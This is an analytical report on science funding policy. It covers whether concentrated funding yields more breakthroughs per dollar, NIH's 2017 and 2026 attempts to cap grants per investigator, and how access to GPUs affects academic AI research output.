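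In *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States*, Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues (2011) identified who funded the early prize-winning work of 45 American laureates in biomedicine. Sixteen had no NIH grant of their own, but seven of those worked under someone else's NIH grant. Carol Greider, for example, was a doctoral student in Elizabeth Blackburn's laboratory. The 96 biomedical laureates in the study were on average 41 when they published their prize-winning work, ten years younger than the average NIH principal investigator in 2008. Young scientists tend to have small budgets, so this is some evidence that breakthroughs don't require a large laboratory of one's own. However, a student in a well-funded laboratory can use its equipment, which a count of the student's own grants would miss.

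*Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found no significant change in laureates' average number of active grants between the four years before the prize and the four years after. Most laureates made their discovery long before the prize, so this result doesn't rule out that success attracts money. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (2020) found that topics whose scientists later won prizes had received the same NIH funding as similar topics, or slightly less. However, the comparison topics were matched on six characteristics related to funding, which would hide some of any difference.

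The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of investigator-led research, shows how much depends on the definition of a breakthrough. The European Commission said that 20% of ERC projects led to one. Rodríguez-Navarro (2026), in *Improving disruptive research in the EU*, disputes this and reserves the term for roughly one paper in 10,000. He counted highly cited papers on graphene, solar cells, lithium batteries and fuel cells, and concluded that the ERC's contribution to the most highly cited was negligible.

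His counts are more favorable to the ERC than his conclusion is. Of 1,343 ERC-funded papers on the four technologies, 17 (1.3%) were in the world's top 1%, compared with 0.5% of other EU papers. But the ERC picks strong applicants, which could explain some of the gap, and the counts do not include what the research cost.

### Small teams and disruption

In its 2026 notice on capping grants, NIH also cited research suggesting that smaller teams do more innovative work. The best-known example is a study by Wu, Wang and Evans, first released as the preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017) and published in *Nature* in 2019. As team size increased, papers, patents and software received more citations on average, but their disruption scores fell.

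The disruption index measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 40, B is 20 and R is 40, the score is 0.2. A score near 1 means the paper has displaced its predecessors, and a negative score means it has mainly developed them.

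Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that small teams score higher on the disruption index because of its formula. Larger teams list more references, which makes it more likely that a later paper citing their work will also cite one of those references, and this lowers the score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, disruption rose with team size. They also devised a measure that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. On this measure, the average rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and Nobel-winning papers stood out much more clearly than on the original index.

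Lin, Li and Wu (2025) had already reported, in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, that the original finding held after adjusting for the number of references. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied to Huang and Xie in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, arguing that the new measure misclassifies development as disruption. Their example is a 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, in sodium soon after another group had produced one in rubidium. The paper scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

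The algebra in the reply also weakens Huang and Xie's test with prize-winning papers. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, at most 100 later papers can cite both, so the score against that reference is at least 0.8. Famous papers therefore get high scores partly because they are cited so often. Larger teams' papers also receive more citations, which could explain some of the rise in scores with team size.

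But the reply only partly supports the original claim. Among papers with the same number of references, larger teams were more likely to produce strongly developmental work, but this does not show that they were less likely to produce strongly disruptive work. The index is also an incomplete measure of breakthroughs, since it classifies a fifth of the 511 Nobel-winning papers as developmental.

The number of authors on a paper is not a reliable measure of a laboratory's size. A PI with 30 staff may publish mostly three-author papers, while a PI with two students may join a paper with 50 authors from a dozen institutions. Limiting a laboratory's grants would not necessarily shorten its author lists, and could lengthen them if PIs pooled their smaller budgets. Huang and Xie found that Nobel-winning papers had an average of 6.45 authors, against 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades,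 but a funder can infer little from this about how much to give each PI.

### Very large laboratories and projects

Defenders of big laboratories often name particular ones. Good Science Project suggests that the laboratories of Robert Langer (drug delivery), David Baker (protein design) and Jennifer Doudna (gene editing) may be "a great thing". It quotes an unnamed friend as saying that a big laboratory can shield a group from institutional pressures. This benefit is plausible, but counting papers or dollars would not measure it.

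The effect of these laboratories' size is harder to judge, because successful laboratories attract money and staff. A laboratory that is very large when its leader becomes famous may have been much smaller when the important work began. Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, had received an American Cancer Society grant in 1995–96, according to Cancer Health. The same charity gave early grants to Victor Ambros and Gary Ruvkun, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in medicine for discovering microRNA, a molecule that helps control genes.

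Choosing examples for their success also leaves out the large laboratories that found nothing remarkable. The table uses invented figures to show why this matters.

| | Large laboratories | Small laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 2,000 |
| Budget of each | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Total budget | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Breakthroughs | 5 | 20 |
| Breakthroughs per 100 laboratories | 5 | 1 |
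| Breakthroughs per $100 million | 1 | 2 |

If a large laboratory receives ten times the funding of a small one and is five times as likely to produce a breakthrough, small laboratories will produce twice as many breakthroughs for the same money. Lists of famous successes from large laboratories, or of small laboratories that won Nobel Prizes, don't show which size produces more for its funding.

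The Human Genome Project is better evidence that some work needs scale, because much of its value came from having nearly the whole sequence. Fortin and Currie acknowledge its impact while arguing against large grants in general. But about 20 centres in six countries shared the sequencing, so the project is stronger evidence for large coordinated programmes than for large budgets for single PIs. Its success also doesn't show how often such projects succeed. Estimating that would require a list of every project of similar cost, including the disappointing ones.

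Large budgets may be most useful after a breakthrough. Good Science Project gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered it, but Howard Florey and others spent years working out how to test and manufacture it. A funder could spread money widely at first and then concentrate it on the most promising discoveries.

### Breakthroughs per dollar

A well-funded laboratory is probably more likely to produce a breakthrough than a poorly funded one. The HHMI study is the best evidence for this, although it doesn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the funding terms. There is no comparable evidence that well-funded laboratories produce more breakthroughs per dollar. The Japanese data and the Canadian data on top-cited papers suggest that they produce fewer, but both concern much smaller sums than the largest NIH budgets. The exception is work with a high minimum cost,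 where small grants would produce nothing.

NIH could test this with its own records. The 349 PIs in its best-funded 1% typically had about 12 times as much money as the rest in 2020. To match other PIs per dollar, they would have to produce breakthroughs about 12 times as often, so if 1% of other PIs made one over some period, the 349 would need about 42. They would make about 12 if the chance of a breakthrough rose only with the square root of funding. The difference is large enough to detect if NIH counts every laboratory, uses budgets from before the discovery and waits long enough to recognise the breakthroughs. More able scientists tend to have larger budgets, so even a count of 42 would not prove that the money caused the breakthroughs. A count near 12 would be strong evidence against concentrating funds in such laboratories.

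## NIH's attempts to cap grants per investigator, 2017 and 2026

NIH has twice proposed to limit how much grant support one PI can hold. It withdrew the first plan in June 2017, five weeks after announcing it. By early December 2026 it had not announced a decision on the second. The biologist Bruce Alberts had called for such a limit in 1985, citing diminishing returns and the limits of a PI's attention.

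### The Grant Support Index

In January 2017 NIH introduced the Research Commitment Index, a measure of support that goes beyond dollars and the number of grants, according to Becker Medical Library's *NIH Grant Support Index (GSI) and Other Metrics*. An R01 was worth seven points, and other types of grant were worth more or less depending on how much of the investigator's attention they were likely to take, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges. NIH did not base the index on dollars because a clinical study can cost far more than a cell biology project without taking more of the investigator's time.

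On 2 May NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced a ceiling of 21 points on the index, which NIH had renamed the Grant Support Index. The ceiling was equivalent to three R01s. According to NIH (2017), an application involving anyone above 21 points would have to include a plan for cutting that person's other grants back to the limit if the application was funded. Collins pointed out that 10% of NIH's investigators received over 40% of its funding, and cited studies of diminishing returns by Fortin and Currie, Cook and colleagues, and NIH staff. He said NIH would pursue the plan whatever happened to its budget.

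NIH lowered its estimate of the ceiling's effect within a month. Collins said in his statement that the ceiling would affect about 6% of investigators and free money for about 1,600 new awards. Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, had given the heads of its institutes the same number of awards on 27 April, according to NIH's *IC Directors' Meeting Highlights* (2017). On 26 May, Michael Lauer told an advisory council that the ceiling would affect 3% to 5% of investigators and free money for 900 awards, according to the minutes in NIH's *Council of Councils Meeting* (2017).

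Both estimates imply that each affected investigator would give up about one award. NIH had 25,674 investigators with RPGs in fiscal year 2015, so 6% is about 1,540 people, who would have given up 1,600 awards. At 3% to 5%, between 770 and 1,280 people would have given up 900. The estimate therefore fell mainly because NIH now counted fewer people over the limit, probably because of changes to the point values, which the institute heads discussed again on 11 May, according to NIH. Small changes to these values could greatly affect how many people were over the limit. Some feedback called for cutting an R01 from seven points to five, which would have let a PI hold four R01s under the same ceiling. Lauer said that very few PIs had that many.

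### Objections and withdrawal

Members of the advisory council agreed that new investigators needed support, but they disliked the cap. They said many of the best investigators were already at the cap and would turn down promising collaborations for fear of exceeding it. NIH had not yet decided how to score grants with several PIs, so a PI could not tell how many points a collaboration would use. Members also thought individual institutes would judge exceptions better than the single NIH-wide process Lauer proposed. Asked about training, Lauer said NIH had considered allowances for people who do a lot of mentoring.

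Critics also challenged the evidence. Council members said that NIH's concern for reproducibility should extend to the data behind its policies. FABBS's *NIH Scraps Grant Support Index, Announces Next Generation Researchers Initiative* (2017) reports "significant concerns" at other advisory councils about how the index assessed research impact. Janssens and colleagues (2017), in *The data and analysis underlying NIH's decision to cap research support*, questioned the validity of both the index and the citation measure that NIH had compared it with, and argued that NIH should have confirmed the threshold with new data. But new data might not have settled where to set the threshold. In Lauer's account, output kept rising with the index, but more and more slowly. Such a curve has no natural cutoff, so the choice of 21 was a policy judgement.

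Others objected on grounds of merit. Good Science Project recalls a Harvard researcher who compared science to a sports team and told the Boston Globe that "you want Tom Brady on the field every time". But the ceiling wouldn't have stopped top scientists from doing research, since a PI at the limit would still have had three R01s. The comparison also depends on NIH being able to identify the top scientists, and its reviewers' scores are a weak guide to who they are.

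NIH dropped the plan on 8 June, at a meeting of about 15 senior researchers who advise the director. Most of them had opposed it, according to *NIH Abandons Plan to Limit Per-Person Grant Awards* (Basken, 2017). Collins told reporters that the plan was a work in progress and that "we didn't have sufficient confidence in it" (Kwon, *Proposed NIH Grant Cap Criticized*).

### The Next Generation Researchers Initiative

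The replacement had no cap. Under the Next Generation Researchers Initiative, NIH's institutes would give priority to strong applications from people early in their careers. The slides that announced it, Tabak (2017), in *Enhancing Stewardship*, identify three groups whose R01 applications had scored well in fiscal year 2016 (generally in the top 25%) without getting money:

| Group | Unfunded applications |
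|---|---|
| Early-stage investigators seeking a first major grant | 193 |
| PIs of up to ten years' standing who had just missed their first renewal | 263 |
| PIs of up to ten years' standing seeking a second grant | 75 |

Half of the 531 applications came from people about to lose all their NIH support, so the initiative was at least as much about keeping investigators as adding new ones. This fits later evidence that, during funding gaps, staff left laboratories with a single R01 but not those with several.

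Kwon put the cost at $1.1 billion over five years, enough for about 2,400 grants, but $1.1 billion is probably the cost of the fifth year alone. Tabak planned to spend $210 million in the first year and add another $210 million in each of the next four, "reaching a steady state cost of ~$1.1B". Since a grant runs for several years, NIH would be paying for five annual groups of grants at once by the fifth year. The five-year total would then be about $3.2 billion. The number of grants also fits this reading, because $1.1 billion divided among 2,400 grants is about $458,000 each, which is closer to one year of an R01 than to five.

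NIH planned to get this money from "reprioritization of funds", which in practice means refusing other applicants. An established PI with one R01 up for renewal and another with five would be equally at risk of being refused. The initiative therefore shifted money towards younger PIs, but did not specifically take it from laboratories where an extra grant adds least.

The number of early-stage investigators NIH funded rose from 1,587 in fiscal year 2023 (NIH, 2026) to a record 1,648 in 2026, 25% above the ten-year average, according to NIH's announcement in October. NIH set this record even though the total number of research project grants fell in both 2025 and 2026, as AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) shows. In 2023 NIH made 7,592 new or renewed R01-type awards and funded about 21 early-stage investigators for every 100 of them. If NIH made no more of these awards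 in 2026 than in 2025, when it made 5,471, the ratio rose to at least 30 per 100.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the initiative. At NIGMS, the number of newcomers had been rising almost every year since 2013, four years before the initiative began. NIGMS attributes the rise to the initiative, larger budgets and a new kind of award. The average age at a first R01 rose from 38 in 1995 to 42 in 2025. The share of PIs with three or more RPGs was about the same in 2025 as in 2020, so although NIH has shown that it can fund more newcomers without a cap, it has not shown that doing so makes funding less concentrated.

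### A voluntary trade

The new award at NIGMS, the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), funds a laboratory's whole programme for five years in place of separate NIGMS project grants. Established PIs who take one typically accept a somewhat smaller total budget in return for steadier funding, fewer applications and the freedom to change direction. Because MIRA is voluntary, it avoids most of the anger that the 2017 ceiling provoked.

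NIGMS now funds most newcomers through MIRA. In fiscal year 2023, 272 of the institute's 313 early-stage investigators got a MIRA and only 26 got an R01 (NIGMS 2024). Three years earlier, 200 of 264 got a MIRA and 52 got an R01. But newcomers have no other grants to give up, so these numbers are little evidence of whether well-funded PIs would accept less money. The professors in Myers and Tham's experiment put a low value on longer grants, which suggests that most would accept only a small cut in return for one. The PIs a cap is aimed at, those who expect to win several R01s, also have the least reason to join MIRA.

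In October 2026 NIH said that it would make wider use of R35 awards, the class to which MIRA belongs.

### The 2026 proposal

On 8 June 2026, exactly nine years after dropping its first plan, NIH proposed a simpler one. A PI could lead at most two, three or four RPGs at once, with no points system, and a grant with several PIs would count in full for each of them. In *Feedback Sought* (2026), NIH traced the proposal back to the 2017 index and said the questions behind it were still relevant.

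Since 25 September 2025, NIH has limited each PI to six applications a year, including renewals and resubmissions (Indiana University, 2025). This limit does little to prevent a PI from holding several grants at once. At the 2025 success rate of 13%, a PI who submitted six applications a year would win 0.78 grants a year on average and, with five-year grants, would hold about four at a time.

The table gives NIH's estimates of what each cap would free. The last two columns are rough calculations that assume 35,000 PIs, about as many as in 2020. They also assume that 10.7% of PIs hold three or more RPGs, as in 2025, and that each additional grant is held by a third as many PIs as the one before.

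| Cap | Money freed a year | Share of RPG money | Extra grants, by NIH's estimate | Grants over the cap | Money freed per grant over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.28 billion | 4.8% | 1,900 | 630 | $2.0 million |
| 3 | $2.04 billion | 7.7% | 3,020 | 1,890 | $1.1 million |
| 2 | $3.53 billion | 13.3% | 5,230 | 5,640 | $0.6 million |

NIH's estimates of how many extra grants a cap would fund match the money freed divided by $675,426, the average RPG in 2025 (NIH 2026). They are therefore estimates of grants running at any one time, not of new awards each year. If each grant lasted five years, a cap of two would add about 1,050 awards a year to the 8,161 that NIH made in 2025. The success rate would rise from 13.0% to 14.7%, while a cap of three would raise it to 14.0%. The rate was 21.3% in 2023. Applications would probably also fall, because PIs at the cap would apply less often,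 and this would raise the success rate further.

The estimates for the higher caps look optimistic. A cap of four would free the estimated $1.28 billion only if the grants PIs gave up cost about $2 million a year each, three times the average. The most heavily funded PIs may well hold some grants that large, but their universities would choose which to end and would surely start with the small ones. If PIs gave up grants of average size, the cap would free about $0.4 billion.

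NIH would prefer to phase the cap in. A PI over the limit would give up one grant each time another came up for renewal, and could not take on a new grant without first making room for it. The alternative is to require every PI to comply within a year. In either case, the university could end a grant or ask NIH to approve a different PI. In one of NIH's examples, a researcher must go from four grants to two, so the university transfers one R01 to an assistant professor in another department and ends another. Only ending a grant frees money for NIH. If universities transferred half of their surplus grants, a cap of two would free about $1.8 billion instead of $3.53 billion. When a PI leaves a grant that has several PIs, NIH may save nothing, because the others can continue it.

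### The responses

NIH received nearly 3,300 comments by the August deadline. It reported in *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* that 40% of respondents opposed the proposal, 32% had mixed views and 27% supported it. Respondents differed less on which limit they preferred than on whether they supported the proposal.

| Preferred limit | Supporters | Mixed views | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
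| 2 grants | 51% | 7% | Under 1% |
| 3 grants | 40% | 32% | 1% |
| 4 grants | 5% | 44% | 33% |
| No cap | 0% | 4% | 50% |

Weighted by the size of each group, about two thirds of respondents named a limit of two, three or four, and about a fifth wanted no cap. Opponents who named four presumably saw it as the least bad option. Respondents chose to write in, so the figures don't represent scientists in general.

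About 750 respondents suggested capping dollars instead of grants, the most common alternative. Around 700 wanted NIH to count grants with several PIs only partially, and about as many wanted it to enforce its existing checks for overlapping projects. About 670 wanted to exempt small grants such as the R03. Another 400 wanted to require a PI to spend a minimum amount of time on each grant, which would limit the number of grants without a formal cap.

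The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB, 2026) supported a limit of three grants per PI. It said this would recover $2.04 billion without affecting the many PIs who hold two grants, while a limit of two would free another $1.49 billion but cause much more disruption. It asked NIH to phase the cap in, exempt grants for shared infrastructure and allow waivers for the leaders of resources such as biobanks. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), found that a limit of three would affect 21 of its awards and 15 of its PIs. In *Proposed NIH Cap on RPGs*, which reported these figures, Collard (2026) warned that public databases can overstate the numbers because they list some awards several times.

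### Counting grants or counting money

Because RPGs vary widely in size, a PI with four small grants could exceed a cap of three while a PI with a single $3 million award was well below it. By Wahls's figures, a cap of three would not affect roughly 80% of the investigators who receive over $1 million a year. The 2017 index was somewhat better because it gave more points to larger and more complex grants, but Lauer himself called it a modified grant count.

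Counting grants is defensible if the PI's attention limits a laboratory, since every grant brings its own staff, reports and renewal. NIH relies on this argument when it says that a cap would improve oversight. The evidence for it is mixed. Berg's data fit a cap of two reasonably well, since returns did not diminish until the third grant, but Cook and colleagues found no diminishing returns as British groups added people.

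A cap on dollars would match the evidence on diminishing returns more closely, because most of those studies measured money. It would also affect many more people. A limit of $800,000 a year in total costs, for example, would have affected a fifth of investigators in 2015. But the most expensive work is often clinical, and Lauer warned in 2017 that the limits basic scientists were asking for would severely harm some clinical researchers. NIH could set separate limits for clinical and laboratory research, or exclude the cost of patients and major equipment from the total. Either would be more complicated than counting grants, but probably no more complicated than the 2017 point system.

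### Ways around a cap

The simplest way around a limit on the number of grants is to ask for larger ones. A PI with four R01s of $500,000 could combine them into two of $1 million, which would satisfy a cap of two and keep the same total funding. Moving to an R35 would have a similar effect, since it would replace several RPGs with one. NIH says that its institutes will examine each budget closely, but the proposal sets no limit on the size of a grant. Some consolidation might be useful because it would reduce the number of applications and reports, but it would not free money for other investigators.

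A PI could also put a junior colleague's name on a grant and keep running the project, or move work into center grants such as the P50 and U54, which are not RPGs. FASEB expects both, and wants NIH to ask for proof that a new PI is independent and to watch for money moving into other kinds of grant. If the junior colleague really takes over, however, they gain a project and the original laboratory loses some control, even though the money stays at the same university. Good Science Project suggests encouraging such transfers by giving priority to renewals in which an established PI steps aside for a first-time one. It has also raised the idea of a lifetime limit on the number of grants, or the amount of money, that one person can receive as PI.

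A cap is harder to apply to joint grants. If a joint grant counts in full for each leader, a PI at the limit has to turn down a junior colleague who wants a co-leader. If it counts as 1/N for each of N leaders, PIs can hold more grants by adding names, and someone with eight grants and three nominal partners on each would count as having only two. FASEB therefore recommends shares based on each leader's actual budget, effort or role.

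### Where the freed money would go

Neither plan reserved the money freed by its cap for people without grants. In 2017 NIH was still working out how to direct it to early- and mid-career investigators. The 2026 table lists the extra grants as available "to support additional PIs", but under ordinary peer review many would go to applicants who already had a grant and were still below the cap.

The newly funded projects would probably be about as good as the ones NIH funds now. At a success rate of 13%, the next applications in line would score between roughly the 13th and 15th percentiles, well within the range where scores hardly predict productivity.

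It is less certain that output would rise, because that depends on what the PIs who gave up grants would lose. Lorsch's figures for first and third R01s suggest a large gain from the exchange, but they probably include papers that newcomers would have published anyway. If a grant gave newcomers only the one extra paper that Jacob and Lefgren found, and the third grant's one paper would not have been published without it, moving the grant would not change the number of papers. NIH might still want to move grants to support more varied ideas or keep people in research, but that would be a weaker case than the one in the notice.

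Phasing in a cap would help show how much the grants above the limit add to research output. Investigators' grants come up for renewal in different years, mostly for reasons unrelated to their performance, so some investigators over the limit would have to give up a grant in the first year and others not until the fourth. If the first group's output barely fell behind the second's, the surplus grants had been adding little. NIH would need to identify everyone over the limit before the policy began and keep counting papers from grants that changed hands. Otherwise, putting another investigator's name on a grant would look like a real loss of output.

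## Access to computing power and the output of AI research

An AI research group that gets half the computing power ("compute") it asked for may be unable to run its main experiment, whereas a biology laboratory that gets half the money it asked for can usually still do some of its experiments. Researchers train neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. If a model needs more memory than the available GPUs have, researchers cannot train it on them, even with more time.

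In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) measured these limits. They timed a few training steps of published models on the kinds of GPU that universities own, tuned the software for speed, and calculated how long the full training would take. The table shows their results for two sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, on H100s, the fastest GPUs they tested.

| Model | 1 GPU | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
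|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 34 days | 16 days | 8 days | 4 days |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Does not run | 220 days | 69 days | 32 days |

For the smaller model, doubling the number of GPUs roughly halves the time, so returns are constant. The larger model does not run on one GPU, and going from two to four cuts the time by more than two thirds. The power function's b is about 1.7 between two and four GPUs and 1.1 between four and eight.

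Eight researchers with one H100 each could train eight of the smaller models in 34 days. If they pooled their GPUs and took turns, they would need 32 days, so for these models it hardly matters how a funder divides the hardware. Eight separate GPUs would produce none of the larger models, while the pool would produce one every 32 days.

Among GPUs that can run the model, spending more brings diminishing returns. Two RTX 3090s, desktop GPUs that cost about $4,000 together, would train the smaller model in 108 days, while four H100s costing $130,000 would take 8 days. The H100s cost about 32 times as much and are 13.5 times as fast, which gives a b of about 0.75. The RTX 3090s are better value for a single run. But slow hardware can rule out a project almost as firmly as too little memory, because a study that needed twenty runs in a row would take almost six years on the RTX 3090s, against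 160 days on the H100s.

### What new training methods have needed

Many important ideas needed very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. All of them contributed to Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024 whose developers published their methods. Researchers could have developed about half of the improvements on eight H100 GPUs, or with no more total computation than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, came out of experiments on one machine with eight older GPUs, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

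Nine of the 36 improvements used almost no computation in total. Most were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed many GPUs at once. For example, ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training over many GPUs, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s for short tests. A group working on a problem like this would get more from brief access to a large cluster than from using a small one all year.

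The amount of hardware used for a typical improvement has roughly doubled every year, according to Barnett, while the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by only 30% a year. The cost of the hardware has therefore risen by about 65% a year. If the trend continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and methods that companies such as OpenAI kept secret, so they probably understate the resources that went into innovation. But researchers with less hardware might have reached the same result with smaller experiments.

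### The gap between universities and companies

In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Of those surveyed, 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud, and 41% said that their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. The survey was small and recruited partly through social media, but published papers give a similar picture. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers from eight AI conferences between 2022 and 2024. (Foundation models are large models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that people adapt to many tasks.)

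More recently, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted GPU details from papers at three leading natural language processing conferences for *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. Among the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used, 36% used one or two and only 12% used nine or more. Newer chips have made these small set-ups much faster, and the median paper's hardware was about 14 times as powerful in 2025 as in 2020.

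Companies have moved much faster. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the computation used to train notable AI models has been doubling about every five months, which amounts to about 4,000-fold growth in five years. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one measures hardware speed and the other measures total calculations, which also rise when a company trains for longer. But the difference is so large that the typical academic has almost certainly fallen further behind, despite getting much better equipment.

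The gap in spending between universities and companies is just as wide. The largest academic computing project in American history is a ten-year, $457 million facility at the University of Texas at Austin. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, or $600 million a day. Even if only a third of that went on AI, it would cover the facility's ten-year cost in less than three days. *Building the AI-Forward Research University* (Kothari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) equates the facility's cost with a few weeks' spending by one of the big cloud companies, which understates the gap.

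### From building models to studying them

University laboratories once trained many of the largest models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) reported that industry's share of the biggest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author grew much less, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. They found that academic laboratories produced about 65% of the quarter of models that used the most compute in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models released in 2022 with over a billion parameters, only one came from academic institutions alone.

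To see which topics academics were leaving, Besiroglu and colleagues also counted words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021. Where these words became 10% more common, the share of papers written entirely by academics fell by 1.7%, and by 2.8% in language modelling. The share would also fall if companies published more, so the decline does not prove that academics left.

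Later data suggest that academics changed what they did within these topics. Papers on foundation models grew from 2% of those accepted at the eight conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024, and about three quarters of the ones that Hao and colleagues collected had an academic as senior author. Only 13% of the collected papers dealt with pretraining, while nearly half studied how finished models behave or perform in use. The gap between industry and academia in building the models themselves has widened further. In 2024 industry produced nearly 90% of notable models, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia, according to Allen and Taufer.

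### Do papers with more compute do better?

Papers that use more GPUs receive somewhat more citations. Chen and colleagues compared 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, adjusting for year, conference, topic, team size and the number of organisations involved. For each paper they took the largest set of GPUs it reported and calculated its maximum speed. Ten times the computing power went with:

- a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the paper's citation rank within its topic and year;
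- a 3.8-point higher chance of being in the most-cited tenth;
- 61% more citations on average.

The last figure corresponds to a b of about 0.21, so doubling the hardware is associated with about 15% more citations. A regression on logarithms, which gives less weight to a few hugely cited papers, implies a b of only about 0.07. Extra compute may therefore matter most for the few papers that become very highly cited, which is consistent with the argument for concentrating money. But compute explained less than 1% of the variation in citation rank, and when Chen and colleagues ranked papers using another database's method, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

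The same selection problem arises as with grants, because well-known researchers and companies have more GPUs and would attract citations anyway. When Chen and colleagues also adjusted for the authors' earlier citations, their experience and their institutions' visibility, the gain in rank fell only from 3.1 to 2.7 points among papers with full data. But a project may also get more GPUs because colleagues already expect it to succeed, and past citations don't measure that expectation.

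The link between computing power and paper acceptance is even weaker. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its rejected submissions, accepted papers on foundation models used more GPUs on average than rejected ones, but Hao and colleagues found that the two groups' GPU use overlapped almost entirely. Accepted papers also had more authors, so some of the difference may be due to labour.

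Poor reporting of GPU use probably hides part of the effect of computing power on research output. In a survey by Hao and colleagues, 46% of first authors whose papers gave a GPU count said they had used more than they reported. Some had left out experiments, and others had reported only their main set-up. Random errors like these make the estimated effect smaller, as they do in studies of grants.

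A more serious problem is that all these studies sample only finished papers. If a group can't run an experiment, it drops the project or chooses another, and the failure never enters the data. A low slope among published papers is therefore compatible with zero return on computing power below the amount an experiment needs.

### Returns to compute within a group

Returns to hardware diminish sharply when measured per paper. The top fifth of papers by computing power accounted for 84% to 90% of the hardware that Chen and colleagues could measure, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. They had roughly a sixteenth as many citations per unit of computing power as the other papers.

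A research group, however, can use extra GPUs to run more projects instead of larger ones. If b is 0.21, putting ten times the hardware into one paper brings 1.6 times the citations, whereas ten separate papers would bring ten times as many. The group can only write the extra papers if it has enough people. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, the median project took four contributors and 123 days. If the contributors work full time and cost $50,000 a year each, and the group uses a four-GPU machine that costs $85,000 and lasts five years, each paper costs $67,000 in staff and less than $6,000 in hardware. Giving such a group a second machine without new staff would add few papers.

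Studies of entire universities lead to a similar distinction, though few concern AI. Smith, Gemmill and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions*, related the computing centres of five large American research universities to their publications. An additional $100,000 a year in salaries for computing staff was associated with 137 more papers. If the spending had caused the whole increase, each paper would have cost about $730, which is far too little to be plausible. Growing universities presumably hired more computing staff and published more papers at the same time.

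*Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) provides much better evidence on cause and effect, from the arrival of the first computers at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970. Similar universities got their computers years apart, and some subjects had relied on hand calculation far more than others, so the economists could compare more and less numerical subjects before and after a computer arrived, at universities with and without one. In the physical and social sciences, publications rose by about 31% in the most numerical subfields and 17% in the least. Citations per paper rose by 51% and 24%, respectively.

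The gains were largest where scientists already knew which calculations they wanted and could not do them by hand. In 1922, for example, meteorologists had a plan for calculating weather forecasts, but they needed a computer to make it work in 1950. Getting a first computer is very different from getting a second cluster, so the size of these gains is weak evidence about AI groups today. Later supercomputers helped only some fields. *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2014) found that they made university chemistry and civil engineering more efficient. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reported no such effect in computer science, but that result predates large language models.

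### Public computing programmes

Governments have begun to buy compute for academics. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) with more than 25 private partners. The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center runs the centre with its counterpart in Texas, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). Britain's AI Research Resource has a similar purpose, and Switzerland planned to give its universities access to 10,000 GPUs, according to Khandelwal and colleagues.

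A programme with 10,000 GPUs could give 2,500 groups four each, which is what a typical group already has, or ten groups 1,000 each, enough for work that hardly any university laboratory can do alone. It could also let groups take turns using many machines at once. Using 1,000 GPUs for a week takes about as much capacity as using 19 for a year. Computing jobs can often run faster on more machines, so when research needs a large minimum amount of computing power, that favours large shared clusters over large laboratories, much as astronomers share telescopes.

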